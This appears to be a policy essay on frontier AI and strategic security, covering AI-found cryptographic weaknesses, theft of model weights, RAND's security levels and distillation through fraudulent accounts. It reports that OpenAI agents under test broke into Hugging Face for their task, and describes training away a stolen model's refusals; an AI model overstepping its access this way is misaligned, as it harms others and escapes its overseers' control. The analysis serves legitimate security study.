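Using a model to write an application in an hour instead of several weeks does not shorten the months of laboratory work. The virus projects needed secure facilities, live samples and animals, which the scientists in at least some of these cases seem to have had. A model is therefore more useful to a state laboratory that lacks only enough expert time than to a terrorist who has only the model. This is a problem for developers because their filters work best against novices.

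### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons depend more on material than on design. The plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which made the uranium and plutonium for the first American bombs, took more than four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's money. Los Alamos, which designed the bombs, took about 4 per cent, so a model that did all the design work for free would have saved the United States very little money.

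The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026) supports this view. The Forum, an industry body founded by AI developers, held workshops with nuclear security experts in 2025. The participants concluded that the main obstacle to obtaining a nuclear device is access to high-quality nuclear material, rather than knowledge. Guards, barriers and isolated control systems protect that material, and a model does not remove them. It might help an attacker piece together public information about a site or deceive the staff, so the Forum expects AI to speed up existing threats more than to create new ones. However, the workshops covered only theft and sabotage at civilian sites, not states that make their own material in secret.

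Allison and Herzog are more worried about such states. They think that models may soon stand in for some of the skilled people a secret programme needs, and that together with 3D printing they may help it to make parts that export controls now keep out of reach. They describe the contest between hiding and finding such programmes with a simple index:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

P is a state's ability to avoid detection at time t, and D is the ability of inspectors and intelligence agencies to detect it. Allison and Herzog start P at 20 and D at 50, which gives the inspectors a 30-point lead. P rises along a smooth S-shaped curve because companies keep improving the technology for their own reasons. D rises in steps because governments usually improve inspections after a shock. For example, the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991 led to broader powers for inspectors.

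They chose these numbers to explore the problem, and the index cannot predict whether or when P will overtake D. The point about timing is still a good one, since a commercial model may improve several times while an inspectorate is getting permission to use a new tool. But AI would also have to shrink or hide the plants that make the material. These are large and give off traces that inspectors can look for, while the final assembly of a weapon can take place in a small laboratory. Allison and Herzog also discuss an objection from the political scientist Alexander Montgomery, that states with weak institutions have often struggled to absorb new technology. They reply that commercial AI is now so widely used that most states will already have skilled users. That may be true of the software, but enriching uranium takes different skills.

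### When the weapon is a discovery

Codebreaking faces almost no physical obstacles, because its product is a mathematical method that a researcher can often test by running a program. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and to find a new attack on a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither result affected systems in use. A cryptographer's blog post, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), explains that anyone with the code can check the attack on a weaker version of HAWK, because it runs in a few hours. The AES result is a subtler speed-up and harder to check. A computer can verify a formal proof of such a claim, but experts still have to check that it proves the right statement.

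On 30 November Anthropic published four papers with results about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions, from an internal Claude model. Hard lattice problems underlie two American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers. ML-KEM helps computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA is for digital signatures. Claude had found a quantum algorithm that solves some of these lattice problems faster than any earlier method when the problems are large enough.

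The last condition matters because a method that is faster on large problems can be slower on small ones. In a made-up example, one method needs 2ⁿ steps for a problem of size n, and a second needs 2 to the power (log₂ n)³. At n = 4,096, the first needs 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ steps and the second only 2¹⁷²⁸, but at n = 512, the first needs 2⁵¹² and the second 2⁷²⁹. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), Claude's method has an advantage only at sizes far beyond those in use.

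In the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of independent cryptographers agreed that the attack falls far short of breaking the two standards, though it expects somebody to improve the attack soon. The panel advised everyone to keep moving to post-quantum methods because quantum computers could break the older ones far more easily. The other three papers helped defenders by strengthening the case for lattices without the special structure that the standards use. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that two members of Congress had asked for a classified briefing hours before the papers came out.

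Two days later, on 2 December, three US agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed more sensitive discoveries, which affected cryptography now in use. The agencies were ONCD (the White House's cyber office), the NSA (the codebreaking agency) and CISA (the civilian cyber defence agency). They saw no immediate and widespread threat, yet the NSA told the operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The next day, Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's NCSC confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and separate from the lattice papers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The NCSC had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to use it.

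Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) identified themselves on 5 December. Researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They have also brought forward their own switch to post-quantum standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

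This is much closer to a method of inventing than the Yemeni rocket is. The models helped produce knowledge that nobody is known to have had before. That knowledge is itself a strategic asset, which its owner can keep secret, disclose or lose to theft.

A state that keeps such a discovery secret could read other states' messages for as long as they use the old methods. It could also read encrypted messages it has already recorded. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt it later, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*. Switching to new standards would not protect messages that a rival had already copied, so the discovery would keep some of its value after everyone had switched.

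A state that keeps a weakness secret risks a rival finding it too, while its own banks and ministries are still exposed. Rediscovery used to take a long time. In the 1970s, IBM researchers discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, and kept quiet about it at the NSA's request. Academic cryptographers did not publish the method until around 1990. Anthropic and OpenAI made their finds within months of each other. They have not said whether they found the same weaknesses, but if they did, a secret of this kind may no longer last long enough to be worth much.

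The companies disclosed that a weakness existed without naming any algorithms, but rivals who hear such news know that a search is worth the computing time. The news also alarms people who can't judge the danger. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of mixed messages in which Bitcoin plunged and the shares of cybersecurity companies soared. The Block reported that the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi had already criticised Anthropic for letting fear build up before it released the lattice papers. A fuller account would have calmed some of this fear, but it might have given attackers the method before anyone had replaced the old systems.

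The companies compromised by warning everyone but explaining the method to very few. A government can urge its own networks to switch while secretly reading the traffic of networks that have not switched. The public warnings in December are consistent with a government doing this, but they are not evidence that one did.

A rival who stole the method would not have to do the research, and a mathematical method may fill only a few pages. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to the findings. They have also tightened security around their most capable models, which makes sense because a thief who stole the right model might be able to repeat the discovery without seeing the findings.

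## The model as a target for theft

A rival can take four things from an AI developer. It can copy the weights, which gives it the finished model permanently. It can learn the training methods, which help it build models of its own. It can collect the model's outputs as training examples for a weaker model. It can also gain access to the model through an account in a false name, which lasts until somebody closes the account.

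### Weights

Suppose that a leading model has 2.8 trillion parameters and that its developer stores each of them in half a byte, which is coarse but costs the model little of its ability. The file then takes up

2.8 × 10¹² × 0.5 = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes

or 1.4 terabytes. A byte has eight bits, so over a line that carries one gigabit (10⁹ bits) a second, which many households can buy, copying the file takes

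1.4 × 10¹² × 8 / 10⁹ = 11,200 seconds

or a little over three hours.

Training a model takes weeks or months and a great deal of money. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American think tank RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Both models date from 2023, and the figures cover only computing, not salaries or failed experiments.

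According to RAND, a thief who has the weights and enough chips needs only the architecture to use the model. The architecture is the plan of how the weights fit together, and the thief may be able to work it out from the weights themselves. The thief does not need the training data, the training code or anyone who took part in the training.

A thief also escapes most of the safeguards. Anthropic could block the Yemeni rocket builders and ban their accounts because their requests passed through its computers. A thief can run the stolen model on their own computers, where nobody filters or logs the requests. The model may still refuse some requests because of its training, but the thief can train it further until it stops refusing.

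The size of the file helps the defender a little. If the servers that hold the weights can send out only one megabit a second, copying them takes about 130 days. Customers would hardly notice the limit, because one megabit a second is enough for several hundred people reading text answers at once. RAND recommends hardware that enforces such limits, but only for developers who want protection from state hackers.

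### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff to an armed break-in. It then defined five security levels, each based on the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort |
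| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

At SL2 a developer keeps the weights on its servers, never on staff laptops, and tracks every copy. SL3 largely guards against insiders. Few employees may work with the weights, and only through software that makes copying difficult. SL4 adds isolated storage and the hardware limits on outgoing data. SL4 and SL5 differ as much in how highly the attacker prioritizes the target as in the attacker's skill. A leading state can mount more than 100 ordinary operations a year, but it rarely assigns a team to one target for years.

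Outsiders cannot easily tell which level developers meet now, because publishing defences in detail would help attackers. They mostly know what companies aim for. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, for example, it said it aimed to stop criminal groups and corporate spies, but not a state that singled the company out, a goal that roughly matches SL3.

A second RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), gives some indirect evidence by applying the same five levels to training methods. It suggests that most leading developers might already take the measures at the lowest levels, and that the third level is probably within reach of an ordinary company. The top two would change how a company works and might require help from the government. These are cautious guesses about protecting methods, and the study did not audit how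 anyone guards weights. Still, hackers have broken into Google, Microsoft and American intelligence agencies, so it would be surprising if a private company could reliably keep out a leading state that made stealing its weights a priority.

In 2024 RAND counted one publicly known case, and arguably a second, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time had leaked. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to selected researchers, and somebody posted them online. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. People who already had access leaked both models, and there was no sign that a foreign intelligence service was involved.

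The small number of publicly known thefts of model weights is weak evidence that states have not stolen any. The owner may not notice the copying, and a state that has a copy would gain little by announcing it. National security experts told RAND that the public never learns of the vast majority of attacks by the most capable states. Most intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years.

### Training methods

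Prosecutors have had stronger grounds for a case when employees took documents. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios's *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The files he took described the chips and software of Google's AI data centres, not model weights. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

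Such knowledge can be worth a great deal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months because of better methods. A rival whose methods are two years out of date would therefore need

2^(24/8) = 8

times as much compute to get the same result. If it stole the missing methods, it would gain as much as if somebody had given it eight times as many chips. For a country that is short of chips, this could be worth more than a set of weights, and the methods would still be useful for its next model.

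The factor of eight overstates what a thief could gain, though. Researchers published many of the improvements from those years, so rivals could use them without stealing anything. Only methods that a developer has kept secret are worth stealing, and competitors may discover those independently.

Methods are also hard to keep secret. A model's weights are a very large file stored in a few places, while a method may be a single idea that a researcher can explain in a conversation. Methods exist in code, documents and messages as well as in people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways methods can leak. The experts they consulted thought the ways that depend on people, such as loose talk at a conference, were highly feasible even for the weakest attackers.

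The main defence is to tell each employee only what the job requires. At the upper security levels, a company would also have to restrict where its researchers travel and whom they talk to. Researchers do worse work when they can't talk to each other, so a developer that protects its methods this strictly may lose some of the lead it is trying to protect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a company might reasonably guard its weights at the fourth level and its methods only at the second.

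### Outputs and distillation

In distillation, a developer sends questions to a strong model, the teacher, and saves the answers. The developer discards the bad answers and trains a weaker model, the student, on the rest, as on any other text. This doesn't require copying the teacher's weights.

This is useful because good examples of how to work through hard problems are scarce. The internet is full of finished programs and proofs, but people seldom write down how they got there, including the wrong turns. A model can produce such a record on request. The most valuable part is the reasoning the model writes before its answer. American developers usually hide or summarise this reasoning, and much of the copying they complain about was an attempt to get it.

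In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University trained Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on only 10,750 examples. To build this set, they selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them, so the examples were in two languages. The project appears in a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which NDTV published in November 2026 as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. So few examples cannot teach a model mathematics from nothing, but Qwen had already learned a great deal from ordinary text, and the examples trained it to use that knowledge.

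A student model does not become equal to its teacher. It may be too small to do everything the teacher does, and its developer can only collect answers to the questions it thought to ask. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Chinese companies of large-scale copying in an April 2026 memorandum, writing that the copies lack the full capabilities of the originals but can sell for less.

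In its own experiments, Anthropic found that distillation from a frontier model can help a student model gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the answers contain little about either subject. Anthropic attributes this to the student picking up a general ability to reason, which helps with nearly everything. Its September 2026 report gave no figures for this, so the size of the effect is unclear. If the finding holds, a developer can't prevent others from copying its model's dangerous abilities merely by having the model refuse dangerous questions.

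Claude's safeguards do not transfer to a student model trained on its outputs. Filters and account checks run on the original developer's computers, and the student's developer decides whether to build similar ones. If that developer then publishes the student's weights, anyone can have a model trained partly on Claude's outputs without Claude's safeguards.

### Access under a false name

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, Russia or Iran. Someone there who gets an account through false papers or a middleman can still use the model like any other customer. The bird flu researcher and the Moscow procurement manager wanted only this kind of access.

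Competitors also want the model, because developers now use models for much of the work of building new ones. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to help develop its internal training systems and advance its research on model architecture. Zhipu, a Chinese developer that calls itself Z.ai abroad, had Claude grade the outputs of other models and write training tasks. Both companies needed to take only the finished work.

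Over ten days, Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, sent Claude almost 300,000 of its customers' requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. It showed the customers Claude's answers as though they came from Kimi and saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

The owner of a closed model used in this way can read the requests. One of Moonshot's customers, probably someone connected with the Chinese military, uploaded footage of a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, all of which reached Anthropic. DeepSeek also passed requests to Claude, some of which contained working passwords for a Russian government database. A state that relies on an American model under a false name sends its secrets to an American company that can cut it off at any time, while a state using stolen weights avoids both problems.

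### The campaigns against Claude

Anthropic first published figures for this kind of copying in February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of one request and its answer. The numbers in the September report were much larger.

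| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The totals cover different lengths of time, so the daily averages are a better comparison. DeepSeek collected about half as many exchanges as Moonshot in total, but more than three times as many per day.

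Even the largest campaign collected little text compared with what goes into training a model. If each of Alibaba's exchanges held 2,000 tokens, they would total about 300 billion tokens, or 1 per cent of a 30-trillion-token training run. A company could not train a frontier model on that alone, but it could do a lot with it in the later rounds of training, where developers use much less text and care much more about its quality.

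Anthropic is an interested party because it competes with these companies and would benefit from restrictions on them. Only Anthropic can see the records behind the figures. Its counts may also include exchanges that nobody used for training, such as some that Moonshot relayed for customers. However, the figures are embarrassing for Anthropic, because they show that its controls failed on an enormous scale for months.

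Zhipu's experience with Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, suggests that safeguards can help protect a model, but they didn't stop the company from trying others. Zhipu tried to collect Fable's answers to hacking problems and gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, specifically because they thought the safeguards there were weaker.

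The American government made its own accusation on 8 September 2026, when the NSA, CISA and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the core of their development strategy. They thought that the Chinese government probably knew, but did not allege that it gave the orders, as The Next Web pointed out in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

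The advisory lists the American models that each company used, but the dates for DeepSeek do not fit. According to the agencies, DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, between late 2024 and the middle of 2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of these models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, both after the period in question. The mistake doesn't clear DeepSeek, though it is a reason not to treat the advisory as a careful record.

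Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, wants an independent body to learn to verify such accusations, because the evidence so far has come from the victims' own investigations. Watermarks might provide better evidence. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government was finding watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones. If officials explained how to detect them, outsiders could test the open-weight models themselves. But they would have to rule out the possibility that the watermarks came from ordinary training data, since every developer trains on text from the internet, and American models have written a great deal of it.

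### The Chinese reply

China's Ministry of Commerce responded the next day in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). It called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use worldwide. It added that American companies have themselves reported distilling Chinese models extensively. The ministry also threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies on this pretext.

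Much of this is right. Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate method and that leading developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. American companies have also learned from their rivals' closed models. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had used OpenAI's output for training, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. The word "theft" is also legally doubtful. Fedasiuk explains that American law gives no copyright in a model's outputs, because copyright requires a human author. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that authors, artists and publishers are suing American developers over the material used to train their models.

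But none of this explains the fraudulent accounts. Most leading Chinese developers publish their weights for others to study and use, whereas Anthropic does not sell to Chinese companies at all. Fedasiuk therefore wants the United States to punish fraud and leave distillation alone. He thinks the right law is trade secret law, with the secret being the model's behaviour across millions of conversations rather than any single answer. A court might not agree that a company can keep something secret while selling the public access to it, although customers must accept terms that forbid distillation.

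The ministry came closest to addressing the accounts when it complained that American companies impose unfair terms, including broad geographic restrictions. Chinese officials had been more accommodating in private. According to NDTV, when American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side defended distillation as standard and made no firm commitment, but was open to acting against real theft of intellectual property. Chinese developers have since asked their regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins.

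### How much of China's progress it explains

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. If they are right, the United States can hope to gain less by stopping distillation, whether through sanctions or better security.

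The first argument that distillation has a large effect concerns cost. DeepSeek became famous partly for a training cost of $5.6 million, which the three agencies call misleading because it leaves out what DeepSeek would otherwise have had to spend on data of the same quality. Just Security argued in June 2026 that China's apparent gains in efficiency did not come from engineering alone. Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation significantly improved coding and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected. Developers short of computing power also have a clear motive, because they can pay for one expensive answer and use it many times, as a former Alibaba engineer told Reuters.

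Fedasiuk thinks distillation explains less than many people in Washington would like to believe. He credits the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. He also regards Moonshot's work on swarms of cooperating agents as its own. He thinks ending the copying would slow Chinese progress but not stop it. DeepSeek had already said in its technical report that the $5.6 million covered only the final training run and left out earlier research.

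China's Ministry of Commerce answered the accusations about Kimi K3 in July by pointing to the extremely short interval between the American and Chinese releases (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). This is a fair argument against the idea that K3 is simply a copy of Fable 5, because the first and longest part of training takes too long to fit in that interval. It is a weaker argument against distillation in the last rounds of training, which can take much less time.

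The public evidence supports Fedasiuk's view better than Washington's. The agencies infer from the scale of the campaigns that distillation is the core of Chinese development. But billions of tokens are not many in this field, and a company may send millions of requests because they are cheap. Anthropic's experiments show that the data could have helped a lot, but they don't measure how much it did. To measure that, someone would have to retrain a Chinese model without the American answers and compare the two versions. Even that comparison would exaggerate the effect if the company could have paid experts, or used its own older models, to write some of the missing examples.

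Distillation is also better for catching up than for getting ahead. The Shanghai researchers warned that too much of it could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs. Axios reported that Kratsios expects the copies' advantages to fade as American companies get better at detecting distillation campaigns. If so, Chinese companies have a strong reason to do their own research as well, and the leading ones are doing it.

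### What a thief still lacks

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), by Andrea and Mauro Gilli, argues that stealing advanced weapons technology helps a state much less than one would expect. Before the First World War, Germany built ships comparable to Britain's new battleship, the *Dreadnought*, within a few years. China's hackers stole large amounts of data on American aircraft, but China still took far longer than Germany had to produce a rival to the American F-22 stealth fighter, and for years it had to rely on Russian engines.

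Gilli and Gilli attribute the difference to complexity. A modern fighter has a vast number of interacting parts, and a small fault in one can ruin the whole aircraft. Engineers avoid such faults with tacit knowledge, much of which belongs to a team rather than to any one person. So a spy can steal the plans without gaining the ability to build the aircraft.

The argument that complexity protects a technology from theft fails for the use of stolen weights. Training a frontier model is complex, but the weights are the finished product, so a thief doesn't have to repeat that work. Someone who steals a fighter's plans still has to manufacture the aircraft, which is hard. To use stolen weights, a thief needs chips, electricity and some competent engineers to get the model running on whatever hardware the thief has. Chinese companies already do this for their own models every day.

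To build the successor, however, the thief needs the training data, the methods, a very large number of chips, and people who have kept thousands of chips working together for weeks. The weights reveal some of the methods, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, but by no means all. A state that steals a model has a frontier model only until the owner releases a better one, which in 2026 has usually taken a few months. It then has to steal again, and the owner may have improved its security by then.

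Even here the argument is weaker for AI than for aircraft, because the stolen weights contain some of the know-how. A stolen model can help develop a better one by writing training code, suggesting experiments and grading the results, which a stolen fighter can't do. The thief could also distil the model as much as it liked, with the model's full reasoning visible and no one tracking the requests. How much this helps depends on how much of AI research models can do without experienced people. That share is growing, but the original owner has the same model, the experienced people and usually more chips, so the thief would catch up faster but not necessarily overtake.

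AI know-how may also be easier to transfer than aerospace know-how. Gilli and Gilli's argument depends on tacit knowledge, but some of the most valuable AI training methods are short enough to explain in a conversation. Using them still takes a strong research team, which Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot have. A state without such teams would get little from stolen methods, though it could still run stolen weights.

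So the missing know-how matters most to a rival that wants to stay at the frontier. A criminal gang that wants to break into hospital networks doesn't need a successor model. It can keep using the stolen one as long as hospitals have flaws it can find.

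## How AI compares with earlier strategic technologies

States have guarded weapons, arms factories and secret designs for centuries, so a model that combines the three may raise only old problems. Comparing frontier models with three earlier technologies helps test this. Nuclear weapons are the usual comparison. Aircraft engines, like models, come from private companies and mostly serve civilians. Cyber exploits, which are code that takes advantage of software flaws, are weapons in the form of files.

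| | Nuclear weapons | Aircraft engines | Stolen cyber exploits | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the damage? | The explosion | The weapons on the aircraft | The code, or whatever it installs | The model, through its software tools, or the weapons it helps people make |
| What makes more of it? | Plants for uranium or plutonium, and for warheads | Factories, special alloys and experienced engineers | A copy command; a new exploit takes skilled people | A copy command; a new model takes chips, data and researchers, with growing help from older models |
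| Can a thief copy it? | The design, but not the material | Slowly, by taking it apart | In seconds | In hours |
| Does the owner notice a theft? | Of a warhead, yes; of a design, often not | Of an engine, yes; of drawings, often not | Often only when somebody uses it | Possibly never |
| Can inspectors count it? | Fairly well | Yes | No | The chips, but not the copies |
| Who owns it? | States | Mostly companies | Spy agencies, criminals and brokers | Mostly companies |
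| How much of its use is civilian? | None, though reactors use the same physics | Most | Very little | Most |

Frontier models share most of their traits with one earlier technology or another. A thief can copy them about as easily as exploits, and their owners and customers are similar to those of aircraft engines. The big difference is that a model can find new exploits, which an exploit can't do, and can also do part of the work of building a better model.

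### What inspectors can count

A nuclear bomb needs a minimum amount of fissile material, so governments can keep accounts of it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly what a state needs for a first bomb. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) distinguish the agency's work from arms control. The IAEA checks that nobody inside a country diverts such amounts from power stations to weapons. Under an arms control treaty, states check each other's compliance with limits they have all accepted, sometimes through very intrusive inspections and sometimes entirely from a distance. People who propose nuclear-style rules for AI often confuse the two.

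Neither kind of accounting works for model weights. Weights have no threshold quantity like the 8 kg used for plutonium, because anyone with one copy can make as many more as they like. An inspector who found no copies in a data centre still couldn't rule out one on a hard drive elsewhere.

Chips are a better thing to count. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works on the comparison. In one of them, Mauricio Baker argues that AI treaties that focus on chips might be no harder to verify than nuclear ones. In another, Girish Sastry and colleagues point out that chips are not radioactive, which makes hidden ones harder to detect. Panda expects politics to be the larger obstacle, as it has been for nuclear inspections.

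### Private owners

Companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two, according to *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024). Private companies also helped to build the atomic bomb. The chemical company DuPont, for example, built the plutonium plant at Hanford. But DuPont never owned a bomb, and in 1946 Congress made the government the owner of the country's fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. Most users of satellite navigation are civilians, but the American armed forces run the GPS satellites. Private ownership of a strategic good is not new, however, since Rolls-Royce and General Electric own their engines.

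Private owners decide when AI goes into use, which is unusual for a technology this dangerous. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* compares the heads of AI companies with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. Voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an unlawful order, while a company head answers to investors.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the company heads. A launch order would kill people within the hour, while a model's release does harm only if other people misuse it, and there is usually time to change course. A government can also overrule a company, as the June order to Anthropic showed, at least while the company holds the only copies of the model. In the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing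 international frameworks, and that the same was true of nuclear weapons.

Private ownership also affects what a government knows. In 1945 the American government knew more about its atomic bomb than anyone outside the project, but in 2026 it relied on two companies to tell it what they had learned from their unreleased models about the cryptography that protects the internet.

### Three roles in one file

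A nuclear state can keep its warheads, enrichment plants and weapon designs in different places, so a thief who gets into one gets only what is there. A frontier model can be the weapon, the tool for making weapons and the secret all at once, so a thief needs to get into only one place to take all three.

*Stealing a model gives the thief both a weapon and a tool for developing others.* A stolen exploit works until the software's owners repair the flaw. A thief with a capable model can use it to break into networks and, after the repair, have it look for another flaw. For missiles and biological viruses, the model mainly helps with design, and the thief still needs a factory or laboratory.

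Unlike a warhead, an AI model can be used to steal another country's models. War on the Rocks reports that OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 to get information they needed for their task. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of these agents, which had set up their own message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A state could give its agents the goal of stealing model weights.

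Cheap attempts could make up for a low rate of success. Suppose that an attempt on a well-guarded developer costs $168, the price of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in AISI's hardest test, and succeeds once in 1,000 tries. A thousand attempts would cost $168,000, and the chance that at least one succeeds would be

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

This assumes that the attempts are independent, but they would resemble each other, and a competent developer would notice some of the early ones and fix the weaknesses they targeted. The developer would probably also defend with a better model than the thief has.

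*Selling or deploying the model exposes its outputs.* A warhead can sit in a bunker for 30 years and still serve its main purpose, which is to deter. A model earns nothing unless it answers questions, and a rival could train on any of the answers. Selling earlier technologies also exposed them to rivals. In 1946 Britain agreed to sell the Soviet Union several dozen Rolls-Royce jet engines. Soviet engineers took them apart and copied them, and a few years later engines based on those copies powered the MiG-15 fighters that fought American pilots over Korea. The engineers had the whole engine to study, while a customer of Anthropic sees only what Claude writes. But Britain could have refused to sell jet engines to Moscow and still sold them to everyone else, whereas an AI company with millions of customers can't easily tell which of them work for a rival.

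*An AI model's safeguards may not survive copying.* Many nuclear weapons carry permissive action links, electronic locks meant to stop anyone without the code from setting them off. Klyman and Piliero report that Jason Matheny, a former US deputy national security adviser, wants an equivalent for AI. A developer can encrypt a stored model, but chips have to work with the decrypted weights. Someone who copies the weights at that point gets them without the developer's filters and can train away the model's refusals.

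When a model is stolen, its owner still has a copy and can go on using it against the thief or in its own defence. But the thief can't meaningfully give the model back, because it could keep a copy. South Africa built six nuclear weapons and then dismantled them, and IAEA inspectors could check the claim by comparing the remaining uranium with production records. A state that promised to delete a stolen model could show inspectors an empty server, but they couldn't tell whether other copies remained.

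Protecting an AI model in one role interferes with another. Very few people should have access to a weapon, a commercial product should reach as many customers as possible, and a secret should stay hidden. Nuclear states can guard warheads more heavily than power stations, but an AI developer has to choose one level of security for the model file. The developer can partly separate the roles by giving vetted users more access than ordinary customers, or by keeping its strongest models in-house. These restrictions work while the developer runs the model, but they don't bind a thief who has the file.

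### Earlier thefts and dual-use plants

Rivals could copy a strategic secret without the owner noticing at the time decades before the first language model. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. The United States still had its own design and did not learn until later what Fuchs had done. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy.

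The Soviet Union needed four years to build a bomb from the design Klaus Fuchs gave it, because it had to find uranium, build a reactor, and extract the plutonium. Historians commonly estimate that the spies saved it a year or two. If Fuchs could have handed over a working bomb and a working copy of Hanford, the American plutonium plant, Moscow would have been ready within weeks. A spy who copies a model's weights comes much closer to doing that, if the state already has the chips to run the model.

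The case of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan suggests that the combination is not new. In the 1970s he copied plans for uranium centrifuges while working in the Netherlands, and Pakistan used them to build its enrichment plant. His network later sold Libya both a bomb design and centrifuge parts for making the material a bomb needs. Libya gave everything up in December 2003 with much of the equipment still in crates. It had never built a working programme because it lacked people with the skill to get the machines running. An AI model supplies some of that skill itself, at least for software work.

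Nuclear reactors are also dual-use, but Klyman and Piliero see a much clearer line between civilian and military nuclear programmes than between peaceful and harmful AI. A power station can run without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium from spent fuel, whereas a single AI model can help with a medicine or a nerve agent. They somewhat overstate how clear the nuclear line is, since France separates plutonium to make fuel for its power stations, and India made the plutonium for its 1974 explosion in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The two technologies differ more in what it takes to switch from peaceful to harmful use. India needed a separate plant to extract the plutonium, and such plants are hard to hide, while the user of a model only has to change the request.

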